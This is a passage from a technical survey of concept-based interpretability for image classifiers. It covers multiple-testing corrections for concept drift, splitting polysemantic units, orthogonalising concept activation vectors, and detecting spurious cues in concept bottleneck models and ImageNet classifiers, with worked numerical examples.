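| Benjamini–Hochberg | 17 of 30 | 819 | 28 |
| Bonferroni | 12 of 30 | 181 | 0 |

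Without a correction for multiple testing, one flag in five is false. Bonferroni removes the false flags but misses more than 80% of the drifting concepts. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice for screening, because someone will look at the flagged concepts anyway. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) makes the same argument for finding meaningful directions, a task it compares to screening genes for links to a disease.

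*Quantifying Local Specialization* notes that the procedure assumes the tests are independent. Tests of latents on the same photographs aren't independent, since one unusual photograph can affect many of them. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) instead uses e-values, a measure of evidence for which the limit on false discoveries holds no matter how the tests depend on each other.

Corrections also affect how many shuffles a random-map test needs. With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, so no concept could meet the Bonferroni limit for 10,000 tests. Meeting it would take at least 199,999 shuffles per concept. None of these corrections shows that the remaining concepts are coherent, since 181 of the drifting ones go undetected here even with Benjamini–Hochberg.

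### Which test to run next

Before looking for a cause, the researcher should compare the activation and attribution maps for a few drifted images. If the attribution stays on the usual content, only the bright spot in the activation map has moved. Otherwise, the researcher can usually choose one of five tests by looking at the drifted images.

| What the drifted images have in common | Likely cause | Next test |
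|---|---|---|
| Low or flat maps, and no sign of the usual content | The concept is absent | Set a threshold from images without the concept, then recompute the drift rate |
| Weak activations whose peaks jump after slight noise | Noise | Compute the drift rate for each activation band |
| An unusual pose, or something covering the object | The part is hidden | Recount using only images in which the part is visible |
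| Strong activations on a second, recognisable content | The concept holds two contents | Make a gallery for each group, then try to split the concept |
| Strong activations where a companion of the usual content appears alone | The concept follows a correlated cue | Mask or edit the cue and measure the activation again |

Working from top to bottom makes sense because the first three tests need only new calculations on existing images. Editing comes last because its results are harder to interpret. *What is Missing?* points out that removing something from a photograph means filling the gap, and the filling may activate or suppress the concept.

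If strong activations still drift after these tests and the images form no groups, the concept has nothing that a name could describe. Leaving it unnamed is better than naming it after its nine strongest images.

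## Entangled concepts: several contents behind one activation

When a concept's drifted images form their own group, the concept is probably entangled. A concept is entangled if each of two contents raises its activation without the other present, and no single description covers both. The dog-and-rug concept is entangled because dogs and rugs each activate it alone. A latent that is active only when eyes and an open mouth appear together is not entangled.

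Entanglement takes two forms. In polysemanticity, one unit responds to unrelated contents. In co-occurrence entanglement, the directions of two named concepts overlap because they tend to appear together in the data, so a "necktie" CAV also responds to beards.

The two forms arise from opposite patterns in the data. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network can represent more contents than it has channels by letting several contents share a channel. Sharing causes the least confusion between things that rarely appear together, such as a beak and a car mirror.

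A polysemantic unit's gallery contains distinct groups of images, and the heatmaps highlight different content in each group. The gallery of a "necktie" CAV may instead look uniform, with men in ties in every picture, even though some of the heat falls on their beards.

### Grouping images by what drives a unit

A researcher can look for polysemanticity by clustering the images that activate a unit according to their appearance, but the result depends on how a second model measures similarity. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) instead groups the images by what happens inside the network, for each unit in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet.

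1. Software collects the 100 images that activate the unit most strongly.
2. For each image, it computes how much every unit in the layer below contributed, by multiplying that unit's activation by its effect on the unit above.
3. It sorts these lists of contributions into two clusters with k-means, which places each list with the nearest of two centres.
4. Each cluster becomes a "virtual" unit, and a new image belongs to the one whose centre is nearest.

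One unit separated into lipstick and boars, and another into hairy dogs and mazes. As measured by CLIP, the resulting groups were more uniform than groups based on the layer's own activations, which describe everything in the picture. For example, with a unit that detects vegetation on the horizon, an aeroplane or a boat elsewhere in the photograph made similar images have different layer activations.

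K-means returns two clusters even if the unit has one content or three, so the clusters alone don't show how many contents it has. The method also uses only the strongest activations, so it would miss the rugs in the dog-and-rug concept.

### One shared content or two

A channel that matters for several classes isn't necessarily polysemantic, since two dog breeds may share a "dog ear" channel. To tell the cases apart, Hesse and colleagues averaged the lower-layer contributions over the images of each class and compared the averages by cosine similarity. They called a channel polysemantic if the similarity was below 0.5. Channel 1660 of a ResNet-50, which matters for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", met this criterion with a similarity of 0.47.

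Suppose three lower channels contribute (4, 0, 2) to a unit on clocks and (0, 4, 2) on cauliflowers. The cosine between these vectors is 4 / 20 = 0.2, so different channels drive the unit in the two cases. Contributions of (4, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 1) for two dog breeds would have a cosine of 0.94.

We can split the unit using the same numbers. The weight from the first lower channel goes to a new clock unit, the weight from the second goes to a new cauliflower unit, and each new unit gets half the weight from the third. On a clock, the new units have activations of 4 + 1 = 5 and 0 + 1 = 1. On a cauliflower, they have 1 and 5. The two always add up to the original activation, here 6, so the network's output doesn't change.

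Hesse and colleagues used a variant in which both new channels keep the whole shared weight and a third channel subtracts the surplus. On validation images of the first class, the first new channel averaged 114% of the original activation and the second averaged −9%. For the second class, the figures were −21% and 125%.

The separation is clear, but the method uses the class labels to assign the inputs and sets its cut-off to separate those two classes. Splitting a channel that detects one content shared by two dog breeds would show how much of the separation the procedure creates by itself. Because it relies on class labels, the method also can't find a mixture of things that aren't classes, such as branches and shadows.

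*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels by clustering the contributions behind a unit's strongest activations. It uses HDBSCAN, which sets the number of clusters automatically and leaves out ambiguous cases, and then splits the weights as in the example above. The table compares the result with three types of SAE on the last layer of the base-sized DINOv2.

| Units | Coherence of the strongest examples | Fit of one description to all activations | Classification accuracy | Variation explained (R²) |
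|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| TopK SAE | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% | 88.6% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

How well a single description fits a unit's activations is a better test of entanglement than the coherence score because it includes weak activations. Splitting the original units more than triples this fit, but DUNE's lead over the Archetypal SAE is small, at 1.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.85 between runs. The coherence score relies on the model's own features, and DUNE groups activations by the features one layer below, so part of DUNE's advantage in coherence may come from how it groups them.

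An editing experiment supports the split more directly. Bağcı and colleagues asked LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images and captions them, questions such as whether a picture contained a cake. They then suppressed the subunits that contributed most to the answer "yes". At several levels of removal, the new captions kept more of the picture's other contents than when they suppressed original neurons or SAE latents. So the network's contents can be changed more independently than is possible by editing its original units.

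Splitting makes the units harder to interpret. The new units are active on nearly everything, sometimes with negative values, and units split from different neurons can duplicate one another.

### When two named directions overlap

Under the definition in *Explaining Explainability*, the CAV of one concept is entangled with a second concept if every image with the second concept scores higher on that CAV than every image without it. A single exception breaks this rule, so it is more practical to pair each image that has the second concept with each image that doesn't, and measure the share of pairs in which the image with the concept scores higher. This share is the AUROC, which is 0.5 if the CAV doesn't respond to the second concept.

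A test of whether a CAV also responds to a second concept needs images of that concept without the first. If most pictures of neckties also show beards, even a perfect "beard" CAV will score them highly.

The cosine between two CAVs is a quicker check. The paper tested it on three sets of synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes, training a network on each.

| Training images | Cosine between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs |
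|---|---|
| All combinations equally common | No positive association |
| Only triangles can be red | Slightly positive |
| Red and triangle always appear together | Nearly as high as between two CAVs for the same concept |

In the second network, a small push along the "red" CAV tended to raise the score for the class "striped triangle", although colour isn't part of that class. The paper attributes this to overlap between the CAVs and argues that the network probably doesn't use red, because the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly.

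That argument has a gap. If triangles are the only red shapes, a network could use red as extra evidence for a triangle without ever making a mistake. Testing it on striped red squares would show whether it does.

The cosine between two CAVs can also reflect the choice of negative examples. In skin photographs, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones, and zero or less with all the others. Both CAVs used images without vascular structures as negative examples. The pattern disappeared when random images were used instead.

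For example, suppose images with regular vascular structures average (1, 0) in activation space, those with irregular ones average (−1, 0), and the negative images, which have neither, average (0, −2). Subtracting the negative average from the other two gives CAVs of (1, 2) and (−1, 2), with a cosine of 3 / 5 = 0.6. The CAVs point in similar directions despite their opposite meanings because both mostly represent the presence of vascular structures.

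### Two directions with a cosine of 0.6

Suppose the "beard" CAV is (1, 0) and the "necktie" CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. A picture with a beard and no necktie produces the activation (5, 0). It scores 5.0 for "beard", but also 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 for "necktie", which is a false response.

To make the directions orthogonal, the researcher subtracts the part of the "necktie" CAV that lies along "beard". This leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling. The picture now scores 0 for "necktie".

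This correction is right if the overlap came from the example pictures. Suppose the network represents neckties along (0, 1), but 85% of the necktie pictures show beards, compared with 10% of the other pictures. The difference between the two groups' average activations is (0.75, 1), which rescales to (0.6, 0.8) at unit length. Orthogonalisation recovers the true direction, (0, 1).

But the network itself may represent neckties along the direction (0.6, 0.8), so that a picture with only a necktie has the activation (3, 4). The table shows the scores in that case.

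| Directions used | Cosine | Beard picture: "beard", "necktie" | Necktie picture: "beard", "necktie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 5.0, 3.0 | 3.0, 5.0 |
| Only "necktie" moved | 0 | 5.0, 0 | 3.0, 4.0 |
| Both moved equally | 0 | 4.7, 1.6 | 1.6, 4.7 |
| Each orthogonal to the other's original direction | −0.6 | 4.0, 0 | 0, 4.0 |

Both orthogonal pairs still give false responses, and the only pair that gives none has a cosine of −0.6. A cosine of zero therefore doesn't prove that two concepts are separate. Scores on pictures that contain only one of the concepts are a better test.

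Orthogonal directions can also have correlated activations, because the input features are correlated. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) reports this for a classifier with eight directions. Forcing the weights to be orthogonal reduced their deviation from orthogonality to 0.00, but the activations still deviated by 2.64. A penalty on the activations lowered their deviation to 0.43.

### Blond hair and neckties

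Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, orthogonalised CAVs for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. They trained all the CAVs together with the loss

L = L_CAV + α × ‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where L_CAV measures how well each CAV fits its own concept, the rows of C are the CAVs, and I is the identity matrix. With CAVs of length 1, the off-diagonal entries of CCᵀ are the cosines between them, so a single pair with a cosine of 0.6 adds 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 to the penalty. The number α sets the weight of the penalty.

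Blond hair and neckties rarely appear together in CelebA. Before orthogonalisation, each concept's heatmap showed negative relevance on the other's region, so a necktie counted as evidence against blond hair. If the two CAVs had a cosine of −0.6, someone with both attributes at a strength of 5 would score only 5 − 3 = 2 for "blond hair". After orthogonalisation, the heatmaps still covered the right regions, and the negative relevance was much weaker.

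The CAVs became almost orthogonal within 300 rounds of training. Their average AUROC usually rose at first, then declined and settled at a slightly lower level. AUROC increased most for "Pale Skin" and decreased most for "Young". In a separate test, values of α from 0.0001 to 1 gave orthogonal CAVs with a higher average AUROC than no penalty, while much larger values reduced it drastically.

These AUROC values come from photographs with the same correlations as the training data. Detecting beards raises the AUROC of an entangled "necktie" CAV on such photographs, so a small drop after orthogonalisation may only mean that the CAV no longer responds to beards. Measuring AUROC on people with ties but no beards, and with beards but no ties, would show whether the CAV became worse at detecting neckties.

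Erogullari and colleagues judged the CelebA heatmaps by eye, and these cover only four pairs of concepts. They also ran a controlled test in which they added a timestamp to some photographs, then added a white box to 50% of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without. The heatmap of the original "timestamp" CAV covered the box as well as the timestamp. After orthogonalisation, the heatmap highlighted the timestamp, and a larger share of the total relevance fell within the timestamp's true outline.

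Editing images gave a similar result. Moving the encoding of a face along the original "necktie" CAV and decoding it produced a picture with a necktie, but also a moustache and glasses. The orthogonalised CAV added the necktie with much less change to the rest of the face.

### General categories, inseparable parts and opposite poles

Suppose a unit is active on the wheels of cars and the steering wheels of ships. Its gallery has two groups, like that of a polysemantic unit. But "round thing with spokes" describes both, and if that is the unit's concept, the unit should also be active on bicycle wheels and cartwheels. If it is, the concept is coherent; otherwise, the description is too broad and the unit is entangled.

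Dreyer and colleagues found a unit that seems to respond to triangular shapes, both in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP sorted the images into dogs and windmills, although the same feature appears to activate the unit in both. A model trained to recognise objects can therefore split a single concept in the network into two.

Lower-layer contributions can also make one concept look like several. A "dog" unit might rely on one set of channels for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. The contributions would then form two clusters, although "dog" describes every image. The clusters are convincing evidence of separate concepts only if they have different inputs and no shared description predicts which new images activate the unit.

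Some parts never appear without their neighbours. When red and triangle always occurred together in the synthetic images, their CAVs were almost identical, and no image from that dataset could separate them. The accurate name for either CAV is therefore "red triangle". An orthogonality penalty would still force the two CAVs apart. If it moved both equally, each would end up 45 degrees from the shared direction, but the data would not determine which way each one turned.

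Edited images can separate a pair of entangled concepts, for example by showing a red square. But if the network wasn't trained on such images, its responses to them may be a poor guide to how it processes ordinary pictures.

A direction can also encode the absence of other concepts. *Explaining Explainability* found that CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often have negative cosines, so the "red" CAV also means "not blue" and "not green". This is correct for a single shape of one colour, and removing the negative cosine would discard a true relationship. But a "necktie" CAV that responds negatively to blond hair is wrong, because a person can have both. The penalty on cosines treats both cases the same, so the researcher has to choose which pairs to separate.

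A unit that tracks a single concept can also look polysemantic if it takes negative values and the software ranks images by the absolute value of the activation. For a unit that tracks brightness, the top images may then include both bright and dark scenes. Ranking the positive and negative activations separately shows that these scenes are opposite ends of one brightness scale.

### Are the categories at fault?

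The windmill and dog-ear unit led Dreyer and colleagues to ask whether a unit should be split by visual differences or by differences that matter to the model. One answer is that many apparent mixtures are the model's own concepts. A network learns whatever features help with its task, and these need not match English nouns. On this view, the unit represented the single concept "triangular shape" all along, and it was a mistake to expect it to represent either dogs or windmills.

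This is a good reason to look for a broader description before calling a unit entangled, but not to assume that one exists. We can test the claim that clocks and cauliflowers form a single concept only if it predicts which other images activate channel 1660.

Images of clocks and cauliflowers activate channel 1660 through largely different inputs, and splitting those inputs produces two channels that each respond to one class. This is also evidence that the channel mixes separate concepts. If clocks and cauliflowers were a single concept in the network, the same inputs should activate the channel for both, as they seem to for triangular shapes.

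This test still depends on human categories, because Hesse and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.5 using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Nearly all pairs of classes below 0.5 were far apart in WordNet. Channel 1660 has a cosine of 0.47, so a stricter threshold of 0.4 would have excluded it. It is better to report the cosine itself, next to a gallery for each group, than to report only whether it falls below the threshold. "Digital clocks and cauliflowers" is the most accurate name for the channel until someone finds a description that covers both.

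## Spurious concepts: consistent activation on the wrong evidence

A concept can activate on the same content across images and still be misleading. People call such a concept spurious, but the term can refer to three faults that need different remedies. The concept's name may be wrong, the concept may detect the right content through a correlated cue, or the classifier may use a real feature that it should not use for the task.

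| Claim | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The name doesn't fit what the unit detects | A neuron labelled "pool table" with one set of photographs and "horse" with another | A better name |
| The unit detects its content through a correlated cue | A "tail colour" prediction that stays the same when the tail is covered | Different training labels or images |
| The classifier uses a real feature that the task doesn't warrant | A bird feeder that raises the score for "hummingbird" | A change to the classifier or its training data |

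Wrong names often come from the images used for labelling. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used two photograph collections to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier by their overlap with outlined objects. Sixty neurons got very different labels from the two collections. Neuron 239 matched "pool table" in one (IoU 0.069) and "horse" in the other (IoU 0.171), both above the usual cut-off of 0.04. The neuron could respond to both, but a label from one collection usually scored below 0.04 in the other. The neuron may still respond to a coherent concept that neither collection has a label for.

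A concept's name can also fit even when the concept relies on the wrong evidence. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) covered a bird's tail, and the network's prediction for "tail colour" didn't change. The network probably infers the colour from the head or body. Such predictions are often right, but they describe the usual tail for that kind of bird rather than the one in the photograph.

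*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports ImageNet classifiers that label photographs of bird feeders "hummingbird" when there is no hummingbird in the picture. The network does detect feeders, so "bird feeder" is an accurate name for the feature. The mistake is that the feature raises the hummingbird score.

### Why repeatability can't settle the question

Suppose every photograph of a horse in a dataset has the same small watermark in the bottom right corner. A "horse" concept that relies on the watermark has a footprint of one patch, with an entropy of zero. The highlighted pixels are nearly identical across images, so its content consistency is close to the maximum. A concept that detects actual horses does worse on both measures, because horses appear in different parts of the image and differ in colour and pose.

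Footprints and consistency scores compare a concept's activations with one another without taking the concept's name into account. If the heatmap highlights the watermark, a reader can see that the name doesn't match the highlighted region. But inspecting the heatmap may not be enough if the cue is another part of the same animal, or if the bright spot and the evidence are in different places.

The remedy is to separate the content from the cue and measure the activation again. The numbers here are invented.

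| | Watermark present | Watermark removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Horse present** | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| **Horse removed** | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Removing the watermark lowers the activation by 4.0 whether or not there is a horse, while removing the horse lowers it by only 0.5. The original dataset contains only two of these four cases, horses with a watermark and pictures with neither. A true horse detector could also have activations of 5.0 and 0.5 in those two cases, so no number of additional photographs from the dataset would distinguish a horse detector from a watermark detector by activation strength.

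### Changing what lies outside the concept's region

Raman and colleagues turned this idea into three tests for concept bottleneck models. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines it, such as the tail for "tail colour". A network respects locality if changing pixels outside this region doesn't change its concept score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

- **Leakage** uses an adversarial attack. Software may change any pixel outside the region, and it searches for the largest change in the score:

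 leakage = mean over concepts of max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|,

 where gⱼ(x) is the score of concept j on image x, and x′ matches x inside the region.
- **Intervention** uses the same formula, but x′ must be another image from the dataset in which concept j has the same true value.
- **Masking** covers the concept's own region, then the region of a different concept that doesn't overlap with it. The score should react to the first mask and ignore the second.

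Raman and colleagues generated images with up to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. They chose each shape independently, so the shape at one position gives no information about the others. All their networks, with three to seven layers, learned to predict the concepts perfectly. Yet leakage was at least 0.4 for every network and above 0.9 with seven layers. With seven layers, it was still 1.0 when they held the number of parameters or the receptive field constant, so they attribute the effect to depth.

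High leakage is therefore poor evidence of a learned shortcut, since these training images contained no shortcut to learn. Like the adversarial attack outside a prototype's box, it shows what could change the score rather than what usually does. The masking results differ, as the table of average changes in the concept scores shows.

| Images | Network | Own region covered | Another concept's region covered |
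|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Concept bottleneck model | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| CUB birds | Concept bottleneck model | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB birds | Label-free bottleneck model | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB birds | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO scenes | Concept bottleneck model | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO scenes | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |

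On the synthetic images, the ordinary bottleneck model has a leakage of 1.000 but a nearly ideal masking result. If a network always gives the same answer for a blank position, say "triangle", covering a square changes the score by 1 and covering a triangle changes it by 0, so the average change is 0.5. The concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector, has a lower leakage of 0.724, but the wrong mask changes its output almost as much as the right one. Raman and colleagues treat the lower leakage as a promising sign for CEMs, but the masking results on the same images weaken that conclusion.

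On CUB, the changes are similar whichever part of the bird is covered. Their small size is harder to interpret because the average includes concepts absent from the image. For example, "red tail" stays near zero when a brown tail is covered. Including absent concepts lowers the numbers in both columns, so comparing the columns is more informative than looking at either number alone.

The intervention test is less suitable for photographs, because two birds with brown tails differ in both their tails and their surroundings, and either difference may change the score. Varied training images helped, since the score changed less when training included more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, the average maximum change fell to 0.06 on synthetic images and 0.14 on CUB and COCO.

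A theorem in the same paper shows how a network can predict a concept without looking at it. Suppose a network already knows some other concepts, and s of their values serve as clues, such as "black head". Each clue is present in at least a share β of images, and when it is present, it predicts the unknown concept with an error of at most α. Then some predictor based on the clues alone has

error ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ.

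With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and s = 10, the bound is 0.05 + 0.028 = 0.078. A "tail colour" predictor could therefore be right in 92% of images without using the tail. The second term is the chance that none of the clues is present, assuming they occur independently. Bird markings don't occur independently, so the real error could be higher.

### Species labels and the bird's head

The usual CUB labels make such shortcuts easy because they describe species rather than individual photographs. If most images of a species show a black leg, majority voting labels every image of that species "black leg", including those where the legs are hidden. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these labels with the original annotations of each image and found that the two agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on about 84%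 when the annotators were certain.

The two standard models in the audit matched the species labels in about 95% of cases. A model that reproduced the image annotations would match them in only 82%, which suggests that the two models recognise the species and infer its usual attributes. This isn't proof, because a single person annotated each image and some of the disagreement between annotations and species labels is human error.

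Species may also be easier to recognise than concepts. On CUB, Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well classifiers learn concepts and species, using average precision adjusted for how common each one is. The median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well the concepts predict the species. Given only each image's annotated concepts, their best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds. For comparison, they used concept scores predicted by networks whose features depend on image patches of different sizes. The networks learned only the concepts, and a separate linear classifier predicted the species from their scores.

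| Patch visible to each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With large receptive fields, concept scores contain far more information about species than the annotated concepts do. Some of this extra information may be legitimate, since a score can reflect shades of colour that a yes-or-no annotation can't. Smaller patches also reduce concept accuracy, because some shapes and patterns don't fit inside them. Switching to a different network may change more than the patch size, a limitation acknowledged in the audit.

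Training for species and concepts at the same time had a clearer effect. The species objective changed what the concept scores represent. With 33-pixel patches, joint training raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Small patches also make it possible to trace each score to its location in the image. The next table gives the share of concepts whose peak was within about 34 pixels of the correct body part in 224-by-224-pixel images.

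| Part named by the concept | Trained on species labels | Trained on image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With species-level labels, concepts for the body, wings and tail activated on the head. Every image of a species has the same concept labels, so the feature that best identifies the species predicts all of them. The 0.80 for head concepts is less impressive than it looks, because a network that always activates on the head will be in the right place for any head concept.

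Image labels improved the placement of body and wing concepts considerably, but tail and leg concepts were still almost always in the wrong place. A stricter test measured how often a concept's peak was closer to its own part than to another part with the same attribute, such as a brown wing and a brown back. The rate was 57% with image labels and 52% with species labels, where chance is 50%. Image labels therefore help more with rough placement than with telling parts apart. The evaluation includes only concepts the network correctly predicted as present, so false detections could be worse.

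Blurring the parts gave similar results. In the 33-pixel network trained on species labels, blurring the part named by a concept lowered its score by an average of 0.437, on a scale from −1 to 1. The reported differences imply that blurring a random area lowered the score by about 0.08, and blurring an unrelated part of the bird lowered it by about 0.28. The score therefore depends partly on the named part and partly on the rest of the bird. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

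Blurring the relevant part lowered a CEM's concept scores, which range from 0 to 1, by only 0.034, compared with about 0.03 for an unrelated part. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The scores show almost no reason for the change because some of the information about the species reaches the final prediction through the concept vectors instead.

### Concepts that follow the background

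The correlated cue can also be in the background. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a CEM's concept vectors before and after replacing the background of a bird photograph. Many of the vectors changed direction noticeably, even though the bird and its attributes were the same.

The RECEM method adds a second encoder to a CEM to collect features that don't help predict the species and keep them out of the concept vectors. During training, it also mixes each active concept's vector with the average vector for that concept, so that a "curved beak" has a similar representation on different birds.

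| Network | Original photographs | Random new backgrounds | Black backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 79.0% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| RECEM | 79.8% | 64.1% | 65.0% |

These figures are species accuracies, so they measure the concepts only indirectly. RECEM reduces the accuracy loss on random backgrounds from 18.8 to 15.7 points, so most of the loss remains. This may be because it treats features as irrelevant if they don't help to identify the species. Open water helps to identify gulls, so the method may keep water in the concept vectors.

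The CEM still loses 16.9 points on black backgrounds, which contain no misleading scenery. The network may depend on the usual background, or it may perform poorly on cut-out birds. In either case, a misleading new scene accounts for little of the drop.

### Training a concept to stay in one place

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Concepts*, constrain the activation map during training. Software finds a concept's peak and multiplies the map by a mask that fades with distance from it:

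mask(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance in grid cells and σ sets the width. With σ = 1, a position two cells from the peak keeps 13.5% of its activation. The mask starts wide and shrinks during training, and a loss penalises the difference between the original and the masked map.

The method reduces accuracy only slightly. It reached 76.1% on CUB, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary ResNet, and 73.6% on ImageNet, compared with 76.4%. The error between the activation maps and maps centred on the annotated bird parts fell from 6.892 to 0.959, and the total activation fell by a third. A compact, weaker map may reduce this error even if its peak doesn't move, so some of the improvement may not come from better placement.

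The mask's main limitation is that it keeps the area around the concept's own peak activation, even if that peak is in the wrong place. If a "tail" concept has an activation of 4.0 on the head and 1.0 on the tail, the mask keeps the head and removes the tail, so the concept becomes more compact but matches its name less well. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can handle spurious correlations poorly, and that its assumption that concepts occupy small regions doesn't suit background concepts.

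Restricting the map also doesn't restrict the evidence, which can come from elsewhere in the photograph. The small patches in the CUB audit do restrict the evidence, but the concepts still moved to the head. Placing the concepts correctly also requires labels that differ between images of the same species.

### Searching ImageNet for cues in the classifier

A classifier can rely on a cue that nobody thought to name as a concept, so the first task is to find candidate cues. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) distinguished core features, which are always part of the object, from spurious features, which tend to accompany it. For each of 232 classes, they chose the five features of a network trained to resist adversarial noise that contributed most to the class on average.

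Five workers then judged each feature from its five strongest images, their heatmaps, and versions of the images altered to increase the feature. If most workers placed a feature on a separate object or the background, it counted as spurious. Of 1,160 features, 160 were spurious, spread over 93 classes. Most of the classes had unusually high or low accuracy, so these proportions don't apply to ImageNet as a whole.

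To test other networks, Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions. For drakes, noise on any spurious region lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by more than 40 points, while noise on any core region lowered it by less than 5. But across four standard networks, they found no significant difference overall between the effects of noise on the two kinds of region. Larger regions contain more noise, so differences in size could affect the comparison.

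Neuhaus and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger the class without the object. To find such features, they multiplied each feature in a class's training images by its weight for that class and looked for the main directions in which the results vary. Each direction makes a contribution to the class score:

αₗ = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × vₗ · (ψ − ψ̄),

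where vₗ is a direction of length 1, ψ holds the weighted features of one image, and ψ̄ is their average over the class. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and ψ − ψ̄ = (3, 4), the contribution is 1.4 × 5 = 7. The contributions of all directions add up to the class score, apart from a constant.

Software then altered a grey image to increase each contribution. If the result showed a feeder without a bird and the network confidently called it a hummingbird, the direction was suspicious. A researcher inspected ten directions per class, which took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes, and a second person checked the ones marked as spurious. The two agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes. The second person didn't check the directions the first had left unmarked, so the search probably missed some spurious features.

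The last step used real photographs from the web that showed the cue but not the object. Four ImageNet classifiers gave many of them the expected wrong label, including labelling bees on a feeder "hummingbird". A feeder was fully visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training images, so a cue can become harmful without appearing in most images of a class.

This test shows that a cue can be enough to trigger a class, while Singla and Feizi use noise to test whether the network needs the cue. A network can pass one test and fail the other. For example, it may recognise hummingbirds without a feeder and still call an empty feeder a hummingbird.

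Neuhaus and colleagues also propose a correction that needs no retraining. It subtracts a spurious direction's contribution whenever that contribution is positive. If a hummingbird score of 12 includes 5 from the feeder, the corrected score is 7. They report that this consistently reduced dependence on harmful cues, with a negligible effect on test accuracy.

### Cues that nobody is looking for

These searches start from explanations, and there is evidence that explanations can fail at this task. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted cues, then tested whether attribution maps, concept-based methods and rankings of influential training images would reveal a cue to someone who didn't know about it. The methods were ineffective, especially for cues such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a cue when it didn't.

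The ImageNet searches are a partial answer, because they found hundreds of cues that nobody had specified in advance. They used adversarially trained networks, whose attribution maps are usually clearer, and Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed the candidates on photographs instead of trusting the maps. But the cues they found were mostly visible objects. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals without a location, and blur is one of these. The searches therefore show that explanations can suggest cues to test, but they don't show that a network with clean heatmaps is free of spurious cues.

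### Unnatural images and useful context

When part of an image is masked, a concept may react to the unnatural black patch rather than to the missing content. A second mask of the same size helps separate the two effects. Placing it on an unrelated part of the bird gives a fairer comparison than placing it at random, because a random mask often falls on the background. In the CUB audit, the drop attributable to the right part was 0.355 when compared with masking a random area, but only 0.153 when compared with masking an unrelated part.

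The fill also matters. Raman and colleagues confirmed their results by repeating the masking with the average colour instead of black. Blurring looks more natural, but a blurred brown wing is still brown, and many CUB concepts are colours. This may explain part of the CEM's weak response to blurring, but it can't easily explain all of it, since the network with small patches reacted strongly to the same kind of change.

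Replacing content with other real content avoids grey and black patches but introduces new cues. Photographs of the cue alone are natural but may differ from the training images in other ways. The evidence is more convincing when several of these methods agree. They do for CEMs on CUB, where one study covered the relevant parts, another blurred them, and the concept scores changed very little on average in both.

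As with heatmaps, context that helps the network can mislead the reader. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that people also use context to recognise things, and a duck is more likely than a hen to be on water, so relying on context is arguably not an error. Raman and colleagues reply that context may well make a concept predictor more accurate, but that its output then no longer shows whether the concept is in the image. A "webbed feet" concept that responds to water may help to identify a duck, but it gives a wrong reason for the prediction.

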